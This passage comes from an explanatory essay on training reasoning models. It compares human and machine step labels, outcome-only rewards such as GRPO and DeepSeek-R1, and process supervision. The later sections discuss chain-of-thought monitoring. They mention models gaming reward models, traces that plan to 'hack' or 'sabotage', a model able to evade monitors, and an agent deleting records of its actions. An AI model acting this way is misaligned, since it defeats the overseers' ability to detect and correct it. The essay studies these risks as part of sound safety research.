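Three million labels is less than four times the size of PRM800K, so a rich developer could pay for them, but they would catch few examples of a rare fault. A one-in-a-million fault would occur about 530 times in the 532-million-step training run estimated earlier, and three million labels would catch three of those cases on average. Three examples may be enough to alert a developer, but they are very few for training a judge. Collecting a hundred would take about 100 million labels.

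The rule also makes two optimistic assumptions. It treats every label as an independent draw, but labellers usually read several steps of the same solution, and those steps tend to share the same faults. It also assumes that labellers will recognise the fault whenever they read a step that contains it. If they notice it only half the time, the number of labels needed doubles.

Having a learned judge read every step doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the judge has somehow learned to detect the one-in-a-million fault, but also flags 1% of sound steps. Over 532 million steps it would flag about 5.3 million, of which at most 530 would be real faults. People would have to check about 10,000 flagged steps for each real fault.

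Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If selection makes a fault 100 times as common among the labelled steps as in the whole run, people need 30,000 labels instead of three million. This is the best reply to the sampling argument, but it works only if the selection rule uses a signal that correlates with faults.

That reason can be missing, as in a probability problem where Lightman and colleagues' judge missed a mistake. Alice moves one of five differently coloured balls from her bag into Bob's, which already holds one ball of each colour, and Bob then returns a ball at random. What is the chance that the two bags end up the same? The solution gave 1/6, based on five favourable outcomes out of 30. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so ten outcomes are favourable and the answer is 1/3.

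Lightman and colleagues' selection rule is good at finding errors like this one, because it selects solutions that score highly but have the wrong answer. This requires an answer key, which many tasks lack. Duan and colleagues' rule needs no key, but it skips any solution on which the judge is confident. In their larger experiment, that left about 40% of more than a million solutions unlabelled. Disagreement among the heads offers limited protection, since they all share one underlying network and may miss the same errors. Khalifa and colleagues also warn that the scores of judges like theirs tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which gives a rule based on uncertainty less information to use. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips on which three reward models disagreed most, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

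Neither rule is likely to find a fault when the judge is confident and the final answer is right, as could happen with the two cancelling mistakes in the shop problem. A more worrying case would be an agent that finishes its task but deletes a record of something it did along the way. Random labels can still find such faults, though it takes about $3/p$ of them, so a developer who uses active learning has good reason to reserve part of the budget for random labels. If a tenth of PRM800K's labels had gone to independently chosen random steps, those 80,000 labels would have had a 95% chance of including a given fault that occurred at least once in about 27,000 steps.

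## The case for labels made by machines

Several of the experiments that support using a small human sample took their labels from a model. Supporters of machine labels want developers to do this openly and on a large scale. They argue that if human labour is the bottleneck, people should stop producing the labels that train a judge, and instead decide what counts as a good step and check samples of the machines' work.

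Besides saving money, machines can relabel a model's latest traces every time the model changes, so the labels needn't go out of date. They can also label the output of the model in training, whereas the human labels in PRM800K are for solutions by a model based on GPT-4. And a developer can buy more computing power far more easily than it can find more people who grade olympiad proofs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which people still supply objectives, safety constraints and independent audits, but no longer evaluate every attempt.

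### Finishing the problem many times

The best-known method comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, a model called the completer takes the solution up to that point and finishes it $K$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. If $c$ of the $K$ answers are right, the step gets one of two labels:

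$$\text{soft label}=\frac{c}{K}\qquad\qquad \text{hard label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>0\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

These are called Monte Carlo labels, after the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. In the shop problem, suppose the completer starts after the two correct multiplications and gets 28 dollars in seven of eight attempts. The second step then has a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. If the completer starts after the false sum of 24 and gets 26 dollars every time, both labels for the third step are 0.

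A solution with ten steps needs 80 completions at $K=8$, and the soft labels are still rough. When the true success rate is one half, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{8}}\approx 0.18$$

Such a step would get a label of 0.25 or less, or 0.75 or more, about 29% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 completions per step.

If each completion is as long as the part of the solution it replaces, labelling a solution of $m$ steps means generating $K(m-1)/2$ times as much text as the solution itself. That is 36 times as much for ten steps and 396 times for the 100-step traces assumed earlier for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. So machines can't practically label every thought this way either. Developers instead use Monte Carlo labels to train a judge, which then scores everything else.

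The first results were good. *Math-Shepherd* used a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 440,000 solutions. It also compared hard labels from a larger completer with human labels on 160 steps from primary-school problems. They agreed 86% of the time at $K=4$, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. On competition problems, the paper's judge picked right answers more often than one trained on PRM800K. The paper credits this to having four times as much data and to labelling solutions similar to those the judge would later score. Using the judge's scores as rewards raised a small model's accuracy on primary-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while using a reward model trained on outcomes raised it to 81.8%.

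### Wrong steps that end well

*Math-Shepherd* reports that its hard labels became less accurate when $K$ was raised above 4. The paper attributes this to false positives, which are wrong steps that the method marks as right. With enough attempts, a completer sometimes reaches the correct answer despite a mistake.

In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution so far has wrongly factorised 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer carried on with those factors and ended up with a fraction. A strong completer noticed that they didn't lead to whole numbers, found the real factors, 19 × 7, and reached the correct answer of 205. One recovery like this is enough to give the false factorisation a hard label of "correct".

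If the completer reaches the right answer from a given step with probability $q$, the hard label marks that step correct with probability $1-(1-q)^K$.

| Completer's success rate from the step | Marked correct at $K=4$ | Marked correct at $K=8$ | Marked correct at $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

At $K=8$, a step from which the completer reaches the right answer one time in ten passes 57% of the time, whether the step is right or wrong. Wrong steps with that success rate are therefore mislabelled 57% of the time, and right steps in problems hard enough to have it are mislabelled 43% of the time. More completions make right steps less likely to fail but wrong steps more likely to pass. Soft labels become more precise with more completions, but they converge on the completer's success rate, which can be high for a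 wrong step that is easy to repair.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace the problem to a confusion between two kinds of model. A value model predicts whether a partial solution will succeed, while a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of future success, but developers have used them to train process reward models. The researchers also tried requiring more successful completions before labelling a step correct, but the process reward models got worse as the threshold rose.

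This would explain why extra sampling hasn't made Monte Carlo labels agree with human ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and the paper reports poor agreement regardless of the sampling budget. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, so if the test portion has a similar mix, a program that marked every step correct would be more accurate.

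A judge trained on Monte Carlo labels gave 88.9 points out of 100 to a step that wrongly treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime, but only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 into 23.

*Athena* reports better results on 50 problems from PRM800K, where labels were 78.2% accurate with a weak completer and 83.4% accurate with a strong one. The small sample and different completers may explain some of the gap. *Math-Shepherd* also found that larger completers produced better labels. In theory, stronger models could make Monte Carlo labels worse by recovering from more mistakes, but neither test shows that happening overall.

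### Repairing the labels, or making them more cheaply

The filter in *Athena* kept only the labels on which the weak and strong completers agreed, and 94.1% of these were correct. When two yes-or-no labels disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the three accuracy figures imply that the completers agreed on about 70% of the steps. If their mistakes had been independent, 94.7% of the agreed labels would have been correct, which is close to the measured figure. The filter worked well because a weak and a strong completer tend to fail on different steps, and it would do little for two labellers that made the same mistakes.

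Xie and colleagues used a language model to filter out recoveries. The model read each successful completion and checked whether a later step explicitly corrected the step under examination. If it did, the completion no longer counted as a success for that step. With one completer, this raised label accuracy from 61% to as much as 71%. The researchers then trained a judge on the corrected labels, replaced labels that differed sharply from the judge's scores, and trained it again. The judge's ProcessBench score for finding first errors rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second. The second stage helped in this experiment, but it is risky because a judge that is confidently wrong will replace good labels with bad ones.

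Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, tackle the cost. Their method doesn't finish the solution at all. It measures how much a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, compared with several wrong ones:

$$r_i=\big[\log p(A\mid q,s_i)-\log p(A\mid q)\big]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[\log p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)-\log p(\tilde A_m\mid q)\big]$$

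Here $q$ is the question, $s_i$ is the step, $A$ is the correct answer, and $\tilde A_1$ to $\tilde A_M$ are wrong answers (the researchers used four). Suppose a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.40 and halves the probability of each wrong answer. The first bracket is 1.39 and the average of the others is −0.69, so the step's reward is 2.08. A redundant step barely changes these probabilities, so its reward is near zero even if the step is true.

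To compute these probabilities, a model reads text, which is much faster than writing it. On 10,000 samples, the method cut labelling time by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98% compared with Monte Carlo labels. The resulting judge also scored higher on PRMBench, another test of step-level judgement, at 58.8 against 38.8. Rewards for the earliest steps were noisy because the model was still far from any answer. A hybrid that used Monte Carlo labels for the first step scored 60.7 and still saved 70% of the time.

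The method still needs the correct answer, and it rewards steps that make that answer look more likely. Even a false step, such as a lucky arithmetic slip, would earn credit if it did this.

### A second model as critic

A critic is a language model that receives the problem and the solution divided into steps, checks each step in turn, and reports which ones are wrong. Because it judges the steps directly instead of relying on final answers, it doesn't need an answer key. It can check the whole solution in one pass, where the Monte Carlo method would need 80 completions.

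Zhang and colleagues compared critic labels with Monte Carlo and human labels by training judges of the same size on each. The Monte Carlo and critic labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from PRM800K. The table gives the judges' results on ProcessBench. The middle two columns cover its hardest set, olympiad-level problems, and the last column averages the scores on all four sets.

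| Source of labels | Training samples | First error found in flawed solutions | Flawless solutions accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Critic | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The score for each set is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Human labels produced the best judge overall, with less than a third as many samples. The Monte Carlo judge was best on primary-school arithmetic, where completers rarely fail, but it rejected nearly half of the flawless olympiad-level solutions. The critic's judge seldom rejected good work but missed most of the errors.

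These results may reflect the critic more than the method. The critic was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that scored 61.2 when Zhang and colleagues tested it directly on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model released in 2024, scored 87.9. Supporters of machine labels can fairly say that critics improve with each generation of models and human labellers don't.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of machine label, keeping a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the critic agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A judge trained on that 40% did about as well as one trained on all the critic's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. For their final judge, which had 7 billion parameters, the researchers started with three million samples and kept half. This judge scored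 73.5, well above both the human-trained judge in the table and the critic that had helped to label its data.

The filter left enough examples for the final judge to learn to find mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer, though it might have been expected to discard the most useful ones. The completer will often reach the right answer from such a solution too, so the Monte Carlo labels mark every step correct. If a critic spots the mistake, the critic's labels conflict with the Monte Carlo labels and the filter discards the solution. On ProcessBench, the final judge still found the first error in 53.9% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for a judge trained on PRM800K and 3.8% for one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels.

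However, it can't remove an error that both labellers make. In this project, the models that wrote the solutions, the completers and the critic all belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Models with similar training are likely to accept the same false step. The critic then passes a related model's mistake, the new judge learns to pass it, and a model trained on the judge's scores is rewarded for it. Pan and colleagues list two known biases of AI labellers that make this more likely or add to it: a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order of the options. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

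It is hard to tell how much of the critic's leniency comes from shared blind spots. The judge trained on its labels missed more than three-quarters of the errors in the hardest set, but the judge trained on human labels also missed 70%. A fair test would compare the critic's mistakes on solutions from its own model family with its mistakes on solutions from unrelated models. People would have to label both sets, because a model with the same blind spots as the critic would miss the same errors.

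### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

The third method makes no step labels. A developer trains an outcome reward model only on whether final answers are right or wrong, and builds it so that its total score divides into a score for each part of the solution. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to two groups, one of which developed PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards). The rewards for each part are implicit because nobody trains the model to produce them.

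The trick is to define the score as a comparison between two language models, the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y$ is the complete solution, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token, including the problem, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Training raises $R$ for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Since the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, every token has its own term, and a step's reward is the sum of the terms within it. That reward is $0.69\beta$ if the trained model gives the step twice the probability that the reference does, and $-0.69\beta$ if it gives the step half the probability.

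This takes very little compute because it needs no completions and no critic. It also makes it practical to update the reward model during reinforcement learning, since each new attempt comes with an outcome label. But the labels constrain only the total reward for a solution, so the model may not blame the step that caused a wrong answer, and a bad step that often appears in successful solutions will earn credit.

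Zhang and colleagues tested two judges of this kind, both called EurusPRM. They did poorly on ProcessBench, scoring 31.2 and 31.3, and wrongly found errors in more than half of the flawless solutions to primary-school problems. In over 40% of the responses the researchers examined, each judge gave its lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. One would expect this from a judge that has learned to recognise wrong answers but has learned much less about the reasoning that leads to them.

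### Training with no labels

Gadetsky and colleagues also drop the answer key. They observe that a language model's own probabilities contain a judgement about each step. They insert a plus or minus sign after every step and read the probability the model assigns to each sign. Then they compare every possible position for the first error, including the case where there is none.

Take the faulty shop solution again, and suppose (with invented figures) that the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.50 after the four steps. The score for a first error at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.63, since the first two steps must be right and the third wrong. The score for no error is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.14. Step 3 has the highest score of the five possibilities, so it becomes the model's best guess. (The researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying, which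 gives the same ranking.)

Used on one solution at a time, this method is just another weak critic. The researchers improved it by placing several solutions in one long text and scoring their error positions together, so that earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They then trained a judge to choose the positions with the highest joint score. The judge was an adapted copy of the model that supplied the probabilities, so the model was in effect training itself.

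The joint score had a flaw that shows the danger of this approach. It could become very high when every solution in the text was labelled with the same error position, wherever the real errors were. The researchers had to add a correction because the model was rewarding consistent labels even when they were wrong.

With the correction, joint scoring helped considerably. On the four ProcessBench sets, the judge scored between 39.8 and 58.3, while the same model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when it judged solutions one at a time. The judge averaged about 48, below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels with a smaller, mathematics-specific model. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs.

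Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may locate errors less accurately than the best supervised judges, but argue that this matters less than it seems. When choosing among eight candidate answers, their judge picked a correct one 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical judge trained on PRM800K's human labels. Used as a reward in reinforcement learning, it raised a small mathematics model's average accuracy by about four points more than checking answers against a key did. If a judge improves the final results, its labels may not need to match people's at every step.

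That is a good argument if the developer wants only good final results. But both tests count right answers, so neither can detect a judge that approves bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. Catching such reasoning was one of the main reasons for labelling steps.

### What people still have to label

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that checking judges by final answers can mislead developers. When the three judges in the table each picked the best of eight solutions, their order reversed. The Monte Carlo judge chose a right answer 65.9% of the time, the critic's judge 65.3%, and the judge trained on human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. But a developer who relied on this test would have chosen the judge that was worst at finding errors on a benchmark with human labels.

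A judge that scores well on one benchmark still needs checking on other kinds of reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, applied Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge to long traces from logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. Four annotators reviewed the steps the judge had flagged as unsupported deductions and confirmed only 9% of them. They confirmed 78% of those flagged by the researchers' own method, which uses a language model to translate each step into a formal operation and a program to track what the trace has established. In one puzzle, the judge missed a step that contradicted an earlier assumption and flagged a later step that correctly withdrew it.

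The comparison put the judge at a disadvantage because it had been trained on mathematics. The researchers also made each method flag the same share of the text, so the judge had to flag its lowest-scoring steps whether or not their scores indicated an error. Still, an answer key would not have shown how few of the judge's flags were justified.

People also have to decide what the labels mean. A hard Monte Carlo label counts a mistaken step as correct if the completer can repair the mistake, whereas Xie and colleagues designed their correction to count such a step as wrong. A developer who wants a model to explore and correct itself might prefer the lenient policy, and one who wants every line of a proof to be true would prefer the strict one. Three of the methods (Monte Carlo labels, mutual information and implicit rewards) also depend on answer keys, and in subjects such as law or medicine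 somebody has to write those keys, if the questions even have a single answer.

All this needs few human labels compared with a training set, but they have to be good. Fang and colleagues' experts often disagreed about which step of a bad proof was the first error. A machine labeller that disagrees with one expert just as often may be no worse than a second expert. A benchmark with a single annotator per solution can't show whether it is, so several careful readers need to label the steps that matter most for checking machines. The expert grading behind *Hard2Verify* was slow, and someone will have to do similar work again when models move on to harder problems.

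## The case for rewarding results and leaving the thoughts alone

Some developers don't judge a model's thoughts and reward only its final answer, which a program checks. There are two independent arguments for this approach. The practical argument is that checking answers takes few resources and produces capable models. The safety argument is that thoughts may reveal more about what a model is doing if nobody rewards or punishes them.

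### Turning one score into a signal for every token

A program that compares a model's answer with a key does the same work whether the model wrote four lines or 65,536 tokens. For code, the program compiles the model's solution and runs it against prepared tests. Yang and colleagues point out that developers can score large numbers of rollouts this way without anyone reading them. Nobody has to decide where a step ends, or which expert is right when they disagree about where the first error occurs.

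But training adjusts the probability of every token, and a check of the answer gives one number for the whole attempt. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. If the model makes $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

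Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the shop problem and gets the right answer, 28 dollars, in four of them. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong attempts less likely, by an amount that depends on the advantage.

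| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Two other parts of the method keep the updates small. One removes the incentive to move a probability far from what it was when the model wrote the attempt, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

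An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually needs a second model, about the same size as the one being trained, to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response. DeepSeek-AI considers that prediction inherently difficult when only the final answer earns a reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which also saves memory and computing power.

### Credit for good and bad steps alike

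In the example, every token in a right attempt gets the same advantage of 1.73, even if it belongs to a false start or a lucky mistake. Every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.58, including those in correct multiplications. Pan and colleagues attribute this credit assignment problem to the whole reward arriving at the last token.

Supporters can reply that much of the misplaced credit cancels out over many attempts. The 16 advantages add up to zero, so a step that appears in every attempt, such as 4 × 3 = 12, gets no net push. Suppose six of the 12 wrong attempts add 12 and 10 to get 24, while the other six add correctly and then make a mistake in the subtraction. The false sum gets a total of 6 × (−0.58), or about −3.5. The correct sum appears in four right attempts and six wrong ones, for a total of 4 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about +3.5. Training favours the correct sum without anyone labelling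 it, even though most of the attempts that contain it failed. These totals are only a guide, since the actual update also depends on the text around each step.

This works less well for long traces, because two long traces rarely contain the same step in the same place. The model has to learn from similar steps across many questions, which takes more attempts. Length also weakens the signal from each token in the version of GRPO that Yang and colleagues describe. That version averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a token in a 5,000-token attempt has a fifth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token attempt with the same advantage.

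Hard questions are a bigger problem. If a model solves a question once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time. At one success in 1,000, the figure is 1.6%. Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. An agent with a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step will finish a 100-step task 13% of the time, but a 300-step task only 0.2% of the time. Step labels would still show how far each failed attempt got before it went wrong. Outcome rewards save human labour but require more computation, and the amount rises steeply as success becomes rarer.

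### What training on answers does to reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first careful comparison of outcome and process training, using primary-school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. The outcome-trained version started with five worked examples in its prompt. It then wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The process-trained version learned to imitate human solutions. Outcome training needed one to four tokens of human-written answer per question, while process training needed hundreds.

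As described earlier, the two versions gave wrong answers at almost the same rate, but the outcome-trained one made more reasoning errors on the way to right answers. The researchers also tested using a reward model to choose among the 96 attempts, and using one during training.

| What the model learned from | How the final answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
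| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The ranges around the figures for flawed steps are again wide. The range for the 12.4% figure, for example, is 2.1% to 22.8%.

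The last row is the most encouraging for supporters of outcome labels. That model's extra training used no human reasoning or step labels apart from the five examples in the prompt. The researchers kept the solution that the outcome reward model scored highest, rather than every solution with a right answer. The rate of flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than work out the final answer internally, but warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

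This is a good reply to the objection that training on answers encourages bad reasoning, but the outcome reward model reads the whole solution, including the steps, so its scores put direct pressure on the thoughts. A developer who uses it avoids paying for step labels but gives up the safety argument for leaving the thoughts alone.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. A flawed step may not matter if a user can quickly check the answer, but a student learning the method needs correct steps.

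### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI applied outcome-only training on a far larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text. The researchers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model's exploration. They prompted the model to reason before answering. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

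The resulting model scored 77.9% on competition mathematics, as mentioned earlier. Voting among several of its answers raised this to 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors. The model also did well on programming competitions and graduate-level science questions. It learned to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had rewarded it for doing either.

Human reasoning still contributed to this result. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The method did not meaningfully improve the performance of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on the competition problems. These smaller models tended to repeat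 themselves as their responses grew longer.

DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Machine labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this adds the costs described earlier.

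DeepSeek-AI accepted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that they added too little to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It also noted that its failure didn't prove the approach unworkable. Its account of the attempt contains no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much weight each reason deserves.

Two other experiments support the third reason. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising during training while its success rate peaked and then fell. The judge had learned from 10,000 rollouts, and the paper lists too little training data as one cause of such failures. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a model learn to produce empty or nonsensical responses that a process reward model scored highly. With a different judge, the model learned to write one step and stop.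 These results show that reward hacking happens, but they don't show that it is inevitable.

Outcome rewards have since become a standard way to train reasoning models. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues call automatically checked rewards a strong foundation for learning and report that GRPO is widely used. However, GRPO works with any reward, so its popularity doesn't show that developers leave the thoughts alone.

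DeepSeek-AI stopped leaving the thoughts alone when it built DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning to make the traces easier to read. Then, to stop the model mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This reward made the traces more readable and the model slightly less accurate. A trained model also scored the reasoning and answer together for safety, while another scored only the final summary for helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore much better evidence for outcome-only training than the more famous DeepSeek-R1.

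### Answers that a program can't check

Outcome-only training needs a result that somebody or something can judge, and many tasks don't have one. DeepSeek-AI found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a reference answer, but was less reliable on long pieces of writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek-AI relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates, because longer training against a learned judge risked reward hacking.

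Some checks are also slow. DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and DeepSeek-R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor at those tasks. Supporters can reply that developers keep finding new kinds of results to check. Yang and colleagues list game outcomes, formal proofs and observable changes in a computer system. These extend the method to many agent tasks, but the case for approving each step starts with tasks whose results a program still can't check, such as writing an insightful essay.

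### Thoughts that nobody rewards

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, is the best-known statement of the safety argument. It uses the more common term for the trace, "chain of thought". Developers usually train a model's visible answers to look helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking answer is weak evidence that the model is safe. In outcome-only training, the trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so it can contain things that training would have removed from an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

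Traces sometimes contain plans to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. An automated monitor can read the traces and flag such passages so that developers can block an action or investigate it. The position therefore allows people and programs to read the thoughts, as long as their verdicts don't become rewards, because penalising thoughts that look bad can make the traces less informative.

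OpenAI has adopted a version of this policy. Its reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders, which score a model's attempts, should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests. A grader that can't see the reasoning has to detect such exploits from the model's actions and results, even if the model openly states its plan in the reasoning.

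The policy is also easy to break by accident. Graders had access to the traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI looked for damage to monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and its analysis supported the view that the accident had done none. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. This is reassuring about those models, but it also means the case provides little evidence of how much the policy protects.

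Korbak and colleagues don't argue for an absolute ban on rewarding thoughts. They think process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks that are hard to evaluate. They say developers might reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability if it greatly improved a model's behaviour.

Outcome-only training may not keep thoughts readable. It rewards thoughts that lead to the right answer, whether or not a person can follow them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a mild example of what can result. Training the answers to look good may also change the thoughts indirectly, because the same network writes both. If human raters see the thoughts, their opinion of the reasoning may also affect how they rate the answers.

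Developers therefore need to measure whether traces remain useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate how easily a reader can follow the traces (legibility) and how much of the necessary reasoning they contain (coverage). The paper advises against training on these ratings, because a measure tends to become unreliable once a system is trained to score well on it. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

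The results have been mixed. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, compared with earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its monitors, but said the evidence came largely from tests in which the models were instructed to do so. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

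A change in a model's design could also weaken the safety argument, because keeping graders away from the trace doesn't preserve reasoning that the model never writes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can run the same layers of a network repeatedly and so do more reasoning before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

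## The case for approving each step of open-ended work

Rewarding results works only if the results arrive in time. If a city asks an AI agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, the city may not learn for ten years whether the advice was good. A developer who wants to train the agent this year can judge only its steps, such as the sources it looked for, the costs it compared and the plan it proposed.

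Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, makes this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for work such as long-range forecasting, government policy, institutional planning and AI safety research. Outcome data for these tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather, while data on what keeps people watching videos is plentiful. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI systems will improve faster at holding people's attention than at helping them make policy.

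People trust a lot of work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting to see what the supplements do.

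Ought also expected capable systems to exploit any measure of outcomes, for instance by tampering with a sensor if that was easier than doing the job. Judging the process removes that incentive, but only if people can divide a long task into short pieces that make sense individually. Ought admitted that history was discouraging, because systems trained end to end on results had replaced earlier vision and language systems built from structured, understandable parts.

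### Rewarding a step without its consequences

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it at Google DeepMind. The optimization is myopic because later rewards have no effect on the current step, and the approval is non-myopic because an overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

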